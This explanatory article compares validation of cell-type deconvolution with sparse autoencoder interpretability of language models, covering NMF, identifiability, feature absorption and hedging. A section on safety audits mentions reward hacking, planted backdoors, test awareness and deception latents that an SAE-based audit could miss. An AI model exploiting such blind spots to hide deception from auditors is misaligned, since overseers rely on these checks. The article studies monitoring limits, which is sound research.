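# Validating unsupervised decompositions without ground truth: what cell-type deconvolution can teach the interpretability of neural networks

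## What is being separated, and why is there no answer key?

Unsupervised decomposition is a family of statistical methods for separating mixed signals. These methods describe each data point as a weighted sum of a shared set of parts, which they learn from the mixed data without labels or examples of the parts. Biologists use them to split the gene activity of a tissue sample into the contributions of its cell types, which is called deconvolution. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, use closely related methods to split a language model's internal numbers into candidate features. A feature here is a property that the network itself represents, such as the language a passage is written in.

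Biologists and interpretability researchers both have to judge their results without knowing the true parts. Biologists have done this for longer. They had reference-free methods for gene expression by 2001, whereas researchers began applying sparse autoencoders, now the usual tool for decomposing language models, to those models in about 2023. In the meantime, biologists devised a range of tests for their methods. Whether those tests could work on a neural network depends on how similar the two problems are.

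### A tissue sample as a sum of cells

A bulk sample begins as a biopsy or a tube of blood. The laboratory breaks the cells open, extracts their RNA (the molecules that carry working copies of genes) and measures how much RNA there is from each gene. For a human sample, the result is one list of roughly twenty thousand numbers. The list combines the RNA of thousands to millions of cells of different kinds (Dai, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A guide to transcriptomic deconvolution in cancer*).

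Pooling makes differences between patients and controls hard to interpret. If a gene's measured expression is twice as high in the patients, their cells may be expressing it more, or the patients may have more of the cells that always express it. Repsilber, Kern and colleagues (2010), in *Biomarker discovery in heterogeneous tissue samples*, studied blood from tuberculosis patients and their healthy household contacts, and found that the share of each cell type varied widely even between people in the same group. In the worst case, two cell types change their expression of a gene in opposite directions and the bulk measurement hardly changes.

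Deconvolution rests on a simple model of the mixing:

X ≈ WH

X has one row per gene and one column per sample. Each column of W is one cell type's profile, meaning how strongly that type expresses each gene. Each column of H gives the proportions of the cell types in one sample. In *Computational deconvolution to estimate cell type-specific gene expression from bulk data*, Jaakkola and Elo (2021) model a gene's expression in a sample as the sum, over cell types, of how strongly each type expresses the gene multiplied by that type's share of the sample.

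Take an invented case with two blood cell types and three genes. T cells express CD3D, monocytes express CD14, and both express ACTB.

| Gene | T-cell profile | Monocyte profile | Sample with 70% T cells, 30% monocytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD3D | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| CD14 | 0 | 20 | 6 |
| ACTB | 4 | 6 | 4.6 |

The proportions can be calculated from the two profiles and the last column. The CD3D reading gives 7/10 = 0.7 for T cells, and CD14 gives 6/20 = 0.3 for monocytes. The ACTB reading confirms these proportions, since 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6. Real measurements are noisy, and different genes never give exactly the same proportions, so methods choose the proportions that minimize the total squared error.

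In this toy case, T cells make up 70% of the cells but supply only 9.8 of the 17.6 units of RNA, about 56%. If an analyst first rescales every profile to the same total, the weights will describe shares of RNA rather than shares of cells. This distinction matters in tumours, whose cells can differ a lot in how much RNA they make. The sum also holds only on the raw scale, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. Repsilber's group found that their method detected differences best on data without a log transform. The model further assumes that a cell's expression does not depend on how many cells like it are present. Repsilber and colleagues say that deconvolution is impossible when expression does depend on that number.

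### Solving for the profiles as well

The worked case used known profiles, an approach that Dai and colleagues call reference-based. The profiles come from cells that a laboratory has sorted by type and then measured or, more often now, from single-cell sequencing, which reads the RNA of one cell at a time. Analysts average the single-cell readings over all cells of a type. The standard calculation, described in *PERT*, a paper on human blood samples, finds the non-negative weights that best rebuild the sample from the reference profiles, then rescales them to sum to one. Semi-reference-based methods need profiles for only some of the types, which suits tumours, where the cancer cells differ from patient to patient but the immune cells are familiar. Reference-free methods use only the bulk data and, usually, the number of cell types to look for. These are the methods that resemble what interpretability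 researchers do.

Many reference-free methods build on non-negative matrix factorization, or NMF. It looks for W and H that minimise

‖X − WH‖², with no negative entry in W or H,

where the bars stand for the sum of squared differences over all genes and samples. The ban on negative numbers has a physical reason, as no cell expresses a negative amount of a gene. It also stops the parts from cancelling one another, so every part can only add something. To read H as proportions, a method has to require in addition that each of its columns sums to one, as *Deblender*, which adapts NMF to gene expression, points out.

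Finding both matrices at once is hard, but when one is fixed, finding the other is a least-squares problem with a sign constraint. The algorithms therefore alternate between the two. Repsilber's program starts from initial values for both matrices and applies the constraints. It then solves for the proportions with the profiles fixed, solves for the profiles with the proportions fixed, and repeats until the error drops below a set limit or it has completed 100 rounds.

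Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed a cheaper alternative that takes a small step each time instead of solving each half completely:

H ← H × (WᵀX) / (WᵀWH)

W ← W × (XHᵀ) / (WHHᵀ)

The outer multiplication and the division work entry by entry, and ᵀ marks a transposed matrix. In the rule for H, the numerator measures how much each profile overlaps with the data, and the denominator measures how much it overlaps with the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction contains too little of a profile, the ratio is above one and the weight grows. No entry can turn negative, because the rules only multiply by non-negative numbers. Lee and Seung also proved that the error never increases from one step to the next.

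To apply the first rule to the blood sample above, we keep the two profiles fixed and start from a guess of half T cells and half monocytes. The reconstruction is then (5, 10, 5) and the true reading is (7, 6, 4.6), so the squared error is 20.16. The numerators are 88.4 for T cells and 147.6 for monocytes, and the denominators are 70 and 230. The new weights are therefore 0.5 × 88.4/70 = 0.63 and 0.5 × 147.6/230 = 0.32, which reduce the error to 0.67. A second step gives 0.69 and 0.31, with an error of 0.02. In a reference-free run, the profiles also start as guesses, and the algorithm needs many samples with different proportions because it can only infer which genes belong together from that variation.

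The outputs are unlabelled. Repsilber's group labelled their columns afterwards by a vote among nine marker genes, five that T cells should express and four that they should not. Jaakkola and Elo, who had the true proportions for their test data, matched each output to the cell type it correlated with best. When no sensible matching existed, they concluded that the method had found some other source of variation between the samples. That can easily happen because nothing in the NMF objective is specific to cells. Age or differences between laboratory batches can also make groups of genes rise and fall together.

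### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation for every token, which is a vector of 768 numbers in a small model such as GPT-2 Small and thousands in larger ones. A single entry in this vector, or neuron, often responds to several concepts that have no evident connection.

Researchers have therefore turned from single entries to directions in the space of activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes the two hypotheses behind this change. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, with weights that depend on the input. The superposition hypothesis adds that there are far more features than the activation has dimensions.

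Directions that outnumber the dimensions cannot all be at right angles, so reading one of them picks up some of the others. An example with three features in a plane shows how a network might handle this interference. If their directions are 120 degrees apart and only the second feature is on, at strength 1, reading along each direction in turn gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5. A unit that sets negative numbers to zero turns these into 0, 1 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are both on at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the same unit recovers the right features but at half their strength. The scheme works well while few features are on at a time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tradeoff in toy networks trained to study the effect, where the nonlinearity suppresses interference but also shrinks the true values.

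Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. It would explain why some neurons respond to unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues cite work showing that such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that takes both hypotheses at their word. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of values, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. In the compact form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give, with the symbols slightly changed:

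z = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

Here a is the activation, â its reconstruction, the b terms are learned offsets, and ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the value of one latent, a learned unit that may or may not correspond to a feature of the model. The matching column of W_dec is the latent's direction. An SAE commonly has between two and sixteen times as many latents as the activation has entries. Training minimises

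‖a − â‖² + λ Σz

over a large body of text. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second charges for every unit of latent activity, at a price λ, and so pushes most latents to zero on any one token. Counting the active latents would be closer to what is wanted, but a count gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Developers also fix the length of each decoder direction at one. Otherwise training could lower the charge by making the directions longer and the latent values smaller, with no gain in sparsity.

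The sparsity penalty makes the SAE understate how strongly a feature is active, even when the dictionary is perfect. Suppose a single feature is on at strength 1 and the SAE has found its direction exactly. The loss for a latent value z is then (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent value is 0.9 instead of 1. Newer variants avoid this shrinkage. The top-k SAE, for instance, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latent values, with k often between 32 and 150.

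*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was among the first papers to apply sparse autoencoders to language models. In MLP layers, which transform each token's vector separately, its method produced dead latents, units that never became active on any text. In a dictionary twice the size of the layer, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to interpret.

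### How closely the two problems match

*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) treats several classical methods, including NMF and principal component analysis, as one factorization under different constraints. Plain NMF does not work on its data because activations contain negative numbers. Semi-NMF solves this by allowing negative entries in the parts and forbidding them only in the weights. An SAE has the same pattern of signs, with decoder directions that can have entries of either sign and latent values that are never negative.

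In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied semi-NMF directly to the MLP activations of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. They arranged the activations of many tokens as the columns of a matrix and factored the matrix into 100 to 400 parts, each a weighted group of neurons. As in tissue deconvolution, the algorithm alternates between solving for the parts in closed form and updating the weights multiplicatively. It then keeps only the largest entries in each part, so that every part involves few neurons. To name a part, which biologists do with marker genes, Shafran and colleagues looked up the tokens with the largest weights on it and had another language model describe what those contexts shared.

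| | Tissue | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| One data point | Bulk sample | Activation for one token at one layer |
| One coordinate | Gene | Entry of the activation vector |
| One part | Cell-type profile | Direction |
| Weight of a part | Proportion | Coefficient (latent value, in an SAE) |
| Limits on the weights | None negative, sum to one | None negative, few above zero |
| Number of parts | Far fewer than genes | In an SAE, more than there are coordinates |

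The match is weakest in the last row. With a dozen cell types and thousands of genes, deconvolution has far more equations than unknowns, so the right profiles are enough to calculate the proportions. For a network, calculating the coefficients takes a further assumption even when the directions are right. In the plane with three directions, adding the same amount to all three coefficients leaves the activation unchanged, so an SAE needs a preference for sparse answers, which deconvolution does not, to select one set of coefficients.

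The mixing is also better understood in cell-type deconvolution than in neural networks. RNA from different cells adds up in the tube. In many transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, the main vector at a given layer is also a sum, made up of the input and the outputs of all earlier components. But those components are blocks of the architecture, and nobody has established that the features add up in the same way.

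### Why nobody can look up the answer

A biologist can, with effort, isolate and measure individual cell types. Repsilber's group used a machine to sort T cells from their donors' blood by a protein on the cell surface, measured the sorted cells' expression, and counted what fraction of the mononuclear blood cells were T cells. The group could then compare the computed expression profile with a measured one from the same people.

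That is often impractical for the samples people want to deconvolve. Jaakkola and Elo mention existing datasets from rare diseases and long follow-up studies, which would be hard to collect again. Some tissue is too fibrous to separate into cells, and some cells die or stick together during separation. Single-cell and bulk sequencing also give different readings for the same set of cells, so even a careful reference is an imperfect answer key. For cancer, Dai and colleagues call creating a gold-standard dataset a major unresolved challenge. Still, each cell is a physical object, enclosed by a membrane, that existed before anyone measured it.

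Researchers with access to a network's weights can read every number in it and rerun the same input as often as they like, but they cannot take a feature out and look at it. A feature has no boundary, and isolating one requires knowing its direction, which is what the decomposition is supposed to find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso state that the field lacks ground truth about the "true features" of a language model. Interventions help only partly. Researchers have found a direction that they can add or remove to make a model more or less likely to refuse requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show it is the only representation of refusal in the model, or a complete one.

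There may also be no list of discrete features to find. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) starts from evidence that activations gather in clusters of related meaning, with a few directions of variation inside each cluster. Its method describes an activation by the regions it falls in and its position within them. Even if that picture is right, an SAE trained on the same activations will return a list of single directions, because that is the only kind of output it can produce. Barez and colleagues report other evidence against a purely linear account, and an argument that some features are not stored objects and only emerge from the way the network's circuits run. They also allow that a network may use concepts that people have no words for.

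Biology has a milder form of this problem. Resting and activated immune cells can be treated as two types in different proportions, or as one type whose gene expression has changed, and Jaakkola and Elo note that either description can work. Tumour cells form a continuum from fully specialised to unspecialised. But once biologists settle on a definition, they can count the cells that meet it, whereas nobody has an equivalent count for a neural network's features.

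### What is at stake in a safety audit

A safety audit examines a trained model for harmful tendencies that its ordinary behaviour may not reveal. Barez and colleagues list typical targets: reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended), misaligned values, planted backdoors that a particular input triggers, and a model's awareness of being tested. They rank recall, the share of real problems that the audit catches, among its top priorities. For audits, they recommend behavioural tests, simple classifiers trained on activations, and automated auditing by other models. They list SAEs under a related task, monitoring a model while it runs.

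An unsupervised decomposition is attractive because an auditor does not need to know in advance what to look for. A classifier for deception requires labelled examples of deception, while an SAE produces a catalogue of latents that someone can search. But the catalogue is only as reliable as the decomposition. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that picks the thousand latents whose descriptions sound most relevant to malice, finds none that contributes to deceptive behaviour, and declares the model safer. A latent with a harmless description may be producing that behaviour. The SAE may also have rebuilt the activations from directions the model does not use, in which case the absence of a deception latent is weak evidence about the model.

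An experiment on sorted cells may reveal that a biologist has assigned a gene to the wrong cell type, but an auditor who reports finding nothing in a model may not learn of an error until the model misbehaves. Barez and colleagues therefore ask auditors to word such reports narrowly, for example by saying that they found no deception circuit among the nodes and edges with the top 10% of attribution scores (estimates of how much each contributes to the output). When the nodes are latents, even this narrow claim depends on the assumption that latents are units of the model.

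## Does a good fit show that the right parts were found?

A perfect fit can come from the wrong parts. Suppose cell type A expresses two genes at levels 4 and 1, and cell type B expresses them at levels 1 and 4. A sample with 70% A and 30% B then has expression levels of (3.1, 1.9), and a sample with 30% A and 70% B has levels of (1.9, 3.1). Profiles of (5, 0) for A and (0, 5) for B give the same levels if the first sample is 62% A and the second is 38% A. Both sets of profiles and proportions reproduce both samples with no error, but they differ in what each type expresses and how much of it each sample contains.

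Many other pairs of profiles fit just as well. The profiles (5 − t, t) and (t, 5 − t) reproduce the samples exactly for any t from 0 to 1.9. As t grows, the estimated share of A in the first sample rises from 62% to 100%. Collecting more samples does not help unless their mixtures are more extreme. If the true share of A always stays between 30% and 70%, every new sample falls on the line between the two old ones, and all these solutions fit it too.

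The same ambiguity exists for matrices of any size:

WH = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H)

Here Q is any matrix with an inverse, Q⁻¹. Multiplying by Q blends the old profiles into new ones, and multiplying by Q⁻¹ adjusts the proportions to compensate. In the example, four thirds of (4, 1) minus one third of (1, 4) is (5, 0), and the new share of A is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The ban on negative entries excludes many choices of Q, but not this one. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) calls a factorization identifiable if some condition on the true W and H guarantees that a method will return them, up to the order and scale of the parts.

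### Marker genes and the corners of a simplex

Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, treated the problem geometrically. The non-negative combinations of the parts form a cone with its tip at zero. The cone must contain all the data and stay inside the region where no reading is negative. Strictly positive data always allow many factorizations, because they lie away from the region's boundary and so leave room to widen or narrow the cone.

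They then proved that the parts are unique for collections of images that meet three conditions. Each image must be a non-negative sum of parts, each part must have a pixel that no other part uses (separability), and the collection must include every combination of the parts. They tested this by running Lee and Seung's algorithm on 256 drawings of a stick figure with four limbs, each limb in one of four positions. The algorithm recovered all 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several of them. The torso violates the conditions because it is in every image. Each figure has each limb in exactly one position, so adding a faint torso to all four positions of one limb reproduces the torso in every image.

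A cell type that makes up 10% of every sample causes the same problem. An analyst could delete it and add a ninth of its profile to each of the other types' profiles without changing the reconstruction.

In biology, the counterpart of the private pixel is a marker gene, which only one cell type expresses. Separability can also apply to the other matrix, in which case each type needs a sample that contains nothing else. Researchers who analyse satellite images call this the pure-pixel assumption, as *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) recounts. For the two-gene example, the two assumptions lead to different answers:

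| | Profiles | Share of A in the two samples | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | (4, 1) and (1, 4) | 70%, 30% | 0 |
| Assuming marker genes | (5, 0) and (0, 5) | 62%, 38% | 0 |
| Assuming pure samples | (3.1, 1.9) and (1.9, 3.1) | 100%, 0% | 0 |

Plain NMF, which assumes neither, may return any of the three. Its answer is unique only if both matrices are spread out enough. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) calls separability of both matrices a strong condition that most data sets do not satisfy. The weaker sufficiently scattered condition is also enough. With three or more types, it does not require pure samples or marker genes, but each type must be absent from some samples and have some genes it does not express. All these conditions concern the true W and H, which nobody knows. Fu and colleagues would prefer conditions on X, which an analyst could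 check, but say these are generally very hard to find.

CAM (convex analysis of mixtures) and Linseed are reference-free methods that rely on marker genes without knowing in advance which genes they are. Both divide each gene's readings by their total and plot the gene as a point with one coordinate per sample. The blood sample from the previous section has 70% T cells. If a second sample has 30%, the T-cell marker CD3D has readings of 7 and 3, which become (0.7, 0.3). The monocyte marker CD14 has readings of 6 and 14, which become (0.3, 0.7). The shared gene ACTB has readings of 4.6 and 5.4, which become (0.46, 0.54). This point lies between the two markers, as it must for every shared gene, because a shared gene's readings are a weighted sum of the markers' readings. The markers are therefore at the two ends, and their coordinates give the proportions of the cell types. With three types,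 the genes fill a triangle with the markers at its corners. The general shape is a simplex, which has one corner per cell type.

Wang, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) introduced CAM in *Mathematical modelling of transcriptional heterogeneity identifies novel markers and subpopulations*. The program discards very weakly and very strongly expressed genes, then looks for the corners of the simplex that most tightly encloses the rest. Wang and colleagues proved that these corners, after rescaling, give the right proportions if every cell type has marker genes and no type's proportions are a linear combination of the others'. *CAM3.0*, a later version, keeps this principle and adds new search algorithms.

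Linseed, introduced in *Complete deconvolution of cellular mixtures based on linearity of transcriptional signatures* (Zaitsev, Bambouskova and colleagues, 2019), starts from pairs of genes. Two markers of the same cell type stay in exact proportion to each other, whatever the mix of cells. In a set of rat tissue mixtures, for example, expression of the liver gene Proc was about 1.89 times that of the liver gene Tat. Linseed keeps the genes whose links to other genes are stronger than chance would produce, and then searches for the corners. Zaitsev and colleagues also removed every marker gene from a simulated mixture of three cell types and still recovered the proportions accurately. The remaining genes presumably still traced the edges of the triangle, as the sufficiently scattered condition requires.

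With two cell types, however, the simplex is a line segment and has no edges to trace. In the opening example, the genes are at (0.62, 0.38) and (0.38, 0.62). No gene lies at the true corners, (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), so a corner search will return the 62/38 solution. The biologist cannot detect the mistake from the error, which is zero for both solutions. To find out whether marker genes exist, the biologist needs evidence from outside the fit, such as gene expression measured in sorted cells.

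The assumption is not generally safe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there are few universal markers in most physiologically relevant settings, and Zaitsev and colleagues note that related cell types, such as monocytes and neutrophils, may lack type-specific genes.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Because the directions of an SAE, its dictionary, usually outnumber the dimensions, uniqueness has to come from sparsity. Suppose that at most k features are active on any token. Even with the right directions, a researcher needs to know that two different sets of at most k features never produce the same activation. This condition can fail if, for example, a third feature points midway between two features at right angles. The first two features, each at strength 1, then produce the same activation as the third alone at strength 1.41.

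The standard safeguard uses the spark of the dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that can cancel to zero with non-zero weights. If two different codes with k active features each gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave at most 2k directions that cancel. As *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains, a spark above 2k makes this impossible. In the midway example the spark is 3, which guarantees a unique code when one feature is active but not when two are.

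Learning the directions as well requires varied data. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the decomposition is unique up to order and scale if the true dictionary meets the spark condition and there are enough samples from every possible combination of k features. Under these conditions, any method that rebuilds the data exactly with k active parts has found the true parts.

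The conditions are demanding, though. In one version of the theorem, k + 1 random samples from each combination of k active features are enough. With 10,000 features and two active at a time, that means about 150 million samples, which is feasible. With 16,384 features and 32 active, there are about 10⁹⁹ combinations, far more than any body of text could cover. These sample counts are sufficient but not necessary. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) showed that if a dictionary has no more directions than dimensions and the samples are well spread, the number of samples needs to grow only like r³/(r − k)², where r is the number of directions. For r = 768 and k = 32, this expression is about 840, though the number of samples also depends on an unknown constant. But this result doesn't cover superposition, which requires more directions than dimensions.

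Other results rely on low overlap between the directions. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) relates the number of features that can be active at once to μ, the largest overlap between any two directions. In the most favourable case, the limit is on the order of 1/μ², or about 100 features for an overlap of 0.1. The paper guarantees that the training objective has a peak close to the true dictionary, but this guarantee is local, so an algorithm that starts far away may reach a different peak.

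For SAEs, *Enforcing Orderedness* cites a 2025 proof that a top-k SAE with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error has unique features. SAEs trained on language models, however, always leave some error. Shi and colleagues review further theorems, with mixed results. One guarantees that a variant of the SAE will recover the features if activations arise in a specified way. Another study solved for the best possible SAE exactly and found that it matches the true features only under stringent sparsity conditions. Nobody has shown that a real language model meets the assumptions of any of these theorems.

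The need for varied data is clearest when two features are always active together. Suppose their directions are f₁ and f₂ and their strengths are always equal. They contribute z(f₁ + f₂) to the activation, where z is the shared strength, and any two directions that add up to f₁ + f₂ reproduce this contribution exactly. A single latent along f₁ + f₂ also reproduces it, with a lower sparsity penalty. Similarly, in tissue, Zaitsev and colleagues say their method will treat two cell types that vary together across all samples as one "supertype". More data of the same kind will not separate them. A biologist might look for a disease that affects only one of the cell types, and an interpretability researcher might look for text that activates only one of the features, but both must first suspect that there are two.

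### Feature absorption

A milder dependence is enough to make an SAE learn the wrong latents. Many concepts form hierarchies in which a child never occurs without its parent, just as the word "short" never occurs without a word that starts with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that the sparsity penalty favours this error in such hierarchies.

Suppose the features "starts with S" and "short" are represented by perpendicular unit vectors f₁ and f₂. The activation is f₁ on a word like "sand" and f₁ + f₂ on "short". The correct SAE has one latent for each feature, so both are active on "short", for a total activity of 2. In an altered SAE, the "short" latent writes f₁ + f₂ instead of f₂, and the "starts with S" latent switches off whenever f₂ is present. Nothing changes on "sand", but on "short" a single latent now reconstructs the whole activation,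 with a total activity of 1. Both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the altered one has a smaller sparsity penalty and therefore a lower loss.

Training can get there gradually. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, a number δ between 0 and 1 measures how far absorption has gone. The "starts with S" latent reads along f₁ − δf₂, and the "short" latent writes f₂ + δf₁. On "short", the two latents have the values 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

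(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

for every δ. If p is the probability that both features are present and q the probability that only the parent is, the average activity is p(2 − δ) + q. It falls steadily as δ rises, however rare the child is. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.20, it drops from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof lets the "short" direction grow longer as it absorbs its parent. With the usual fixed length of one, the activity on "short" falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of 1, which still favours absorption. In a top-k SAE, absorption frees one of the k places for another latent, which can improve the fit.

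In absorption, the data lack the variety that Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires. The word "short" never occurs without its first letter, so f₂ never appears on its own in the text.

Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S reliably, but it did not activate on "short", while another latent responded to variants of that word. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a word's first letter from the model's activations. The "short" latent's direction overlapped only slightly with the probe's, at a cosine of 0.12, but the latent was about five times as active as the S latent usually was, so it contributed a similar amount in the probe's direction. Switching off the "short" latent made the model worse at naming the first letter of "short", but had hardly any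 effect when they first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe's.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. A latent affected by absorption is hard for an auditor to catch because its direction is right and its strongest examples all fit its label. A latent for deception could look just as convincing but fail to activate on one kind of deception that a more specific latent has absorbed.

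*HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) uses "absorption" for a more extreme outcome, in which a whole family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, collapses into one direction. Suppose k members of the family are active, each differing from the shared direction by a residual of size α, and the training loss includes a penalty of λ for each active latent. Coding every member separately adds kλ to the loss. Coding only the shared direction adds λ plus a squared error of kα², and this total is smaller when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). For α = 0.5, that threshold is 0.5 with two active members and about 0.31 with five.

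Zhang looked for signs of this threshold in SAEs trained on Pythia-160m, a small language model, using word families from the lexical database WordNet. In families not used to choose the statistic, the gap between parent and child directions followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Families with randomized siblings did not show the effect. This supports the theory in one model, although WordNet's families reflect how people group words, and the model may group them differently.

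### Feature hedging

Absorption can occur only if there are enough latents for both features. If there are too few, minimizing reconstruction error itself produces wrong parts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging.

Suppose an SAE has only one latent, which reads and writes along one direction, and the same parent is active alone on 30% of tokens and together with the child on 10%. If the latent points exactly along f₁, it reconstructs the parent perfectly but misses the child completely, so the average squared error is 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If the latent is tilted towards the child, to about 0.96f₁ + 0.29f₂, the error on the parent alone rises to 0.08, because the reconstruction now contains a little of the absent child. The error on the two together falls from 1 to about 0.44. The average is then about 0.07, some 30% lower than with the correct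 direction. Squared error penalizes one large miss more than several small ones, so the best-fitting latent is a mixture of parent and child. A researcher who chose between these two SAEs by explained variance would therefore choose the one with the wrong direction.

A higher sparsity penalty does not correct this, because the child appears only when the parent has already activated the latent, so mixing in some of the child does not activate the latent on any additional tokens. The error can also occur without a hierarchy. When Chanin and colleagues made the two features negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the missing one. When the features were positively correlated but could occur separately, a strong enough penalty restored the right direction. When the features were independent, the latent was correct, but the SAE's constant offset included the missing feature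 at its average strength.

To look for hedging in language models, the team added 64 latents to trained SAEs and trained them further, alongside copies without the new latents. If an old latent had included part of a feature that a new latent now represents, the old latent's direction should shift along the new one's. The team measured this shift and subtracted the value expected for random directions. They tested SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 latents. The narrow SAEs hedged far more, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but the measure stayed above zero even for the widest. It captures only the shift caused by adding 64 latents, so it cannot show how far the old directions are from the true ones.

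Making an SAE wider reduces hedging but worsens absorption, because more child features get their own latents. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small groups of latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, were designed to prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues found that these SAEs hedge more, because each small group acts like a very narrow SAE. Adjusting how much each group counts in training improved the balance between the two problems but eliminated neither.

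## How was deconvolution tested on mixtures of known composition?

A wrong decomposition can fit the data as well as the right one, so biologists also test deconvolution methods on samples whose composition they already know. They combine purified components in recorded proportions, apply a method to the bulk measurement, and compare its estimates with those proportions. The components can be single-cell readings summed by computer, RNA from purified cells, or whole cells. According to Dai and colleagues, simulated mixtures are convenient but oversimplified, while designs closer to real tissue require more laboratory work.

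### Adding up single cells

The easiest mixture of known composition to make is a pseudobulk, a simulated bulk sample that is the sum of single-cell measurements. *Benchmarking of cell type deconvolution pipelines for transcriptomics data* (Avila Cobos, Alquicira-Hernandez and colleagues, 2020) used pseudobulks to compare 20 methods. The researchers made 1,000 mixtures from each of five single-cell datasets, three from human pancreas, one from kidney and one from blood. For the pancreas and blood mixtures, a program chose between two and five cell types at random and gave each a share in steps of 5 percentage points. It then drew cells at random in those proportions and added up their readings. The largest mixtures had 1,200 cells.

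The benchmark scored each method by the correlation between estimated and true proportions, and by the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the typical size of the difference between them. A method can do well on one score and poorly on the other. If a cell type makes up 10%, 20% and 30% of three samples and a method estimates 5%, 10% and 15%, the correlation is a perfect 1, but every estimate is half the true value and the RMSE is about 11 percentage points. A high correlation is enough for a biologist who wants to rank patients by their proportion of T cells, but measuring the proportions themselves also requires a low RMSE.

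The best methods had a median RMSE below 5 percentage points. They included non-negative least squares (the standard reference-based calculation) and CIBERSORT (a widely used program based on outlier-tolerant regression). Taking logarithms of the data first made the median RMSE two to four times as large, as expected when the model adds up raw expression. Two versions of NMF that received lists of marker genes, but not their expression values, were among the least accurate methods.

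An error of 5 percentage points matters much more for a cell type with a 5% share than for one with a 40% share, and Avila Cobos and colleagues found larger relative errors for smaller shares. They also made the blood data easier to deconvolve by merging six closely related kinds of T cell from the original dataset into one, because other researchers had failed to tell them apart.

The team also tested mixtures that contain a cell type missing from the reference, by removing one type at a time from the reference. No combination of method and normalization then gave accurate proportions. When monocytes were missing from the blood reference, the largest errors were in the estimates for dendritic cells, which have a similar profile (a correlation of 0.85 over the marker genes). Removing acinar cells from one of the pancreas references distorted the estimates for every other type, although the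 acinar profile resembled none of them. As in feature hedging, the signal of a missing part is still in the data, and a method that minimizes error will assign it to whichever remaining parts fit it best.

These scores are partly circular, because one dataset supplied both the mixtures and the reference. Avila Cobos and colleagues built the reference from half of the cells in each dataset and the mixtures from the other half. The halves shared the same donors, laboratory, sequencing method and cell-type labels, so the average profile of a cell type was nearly the same in both. A pseudobulk sample made this way equals the reference profiles multiplied by the chosen proportions, plus a little sampling noise, which is the model X ≈ WH that most of the methods assume. The test can therefore show that an algorithm solves the equation, but not that the equation describes tissue. When the team put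 each donor's cells in only one half, the errors rose slightly, though the laboratory and sequencing method were still the same. The same caution applies when interpretability researchers make artificial activations by adding chosen directions.

### Why simple pseudobulk varies too little

Random selection of cells causes another problem, because adding up hundreds of random cells averages away the differences between patients. Hu and Chikina (2024) examined this problem in *Heterogeneous pseudobulk simulation enables realistic benchmarking of cell-type deconvolution methods*.

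Suppose a gene's expression in one cell type has a variance of 1 between patients and a variance of 1 between the cells of each patient. In a real sample, all the cells come from one patient, so the average over 500 of them has a variance between samples of 1 + 1/500, or about 1. If a simulated sample draws its 500 cells at random from many patients, the variance is (1 + 1)/500 = 0.004, about 250 times smaller. The cell type then has almost the same profile in every simulated sample, and the samples differ in little except their cell-type proportions.

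Hu and Chikina illustrated this using 31,823 cancer cells from 28 patients with medulloblastoma, a brain cancer that has four genetic subtypes. They looked at 22 genes whose expression differs between the subtypes. The expression patterns differed clearly between real patients but hardly at all between simulated samples, each of which was made of cells from all the subtypes. Samples simulated with the 2020 benchmark's method also varied little.

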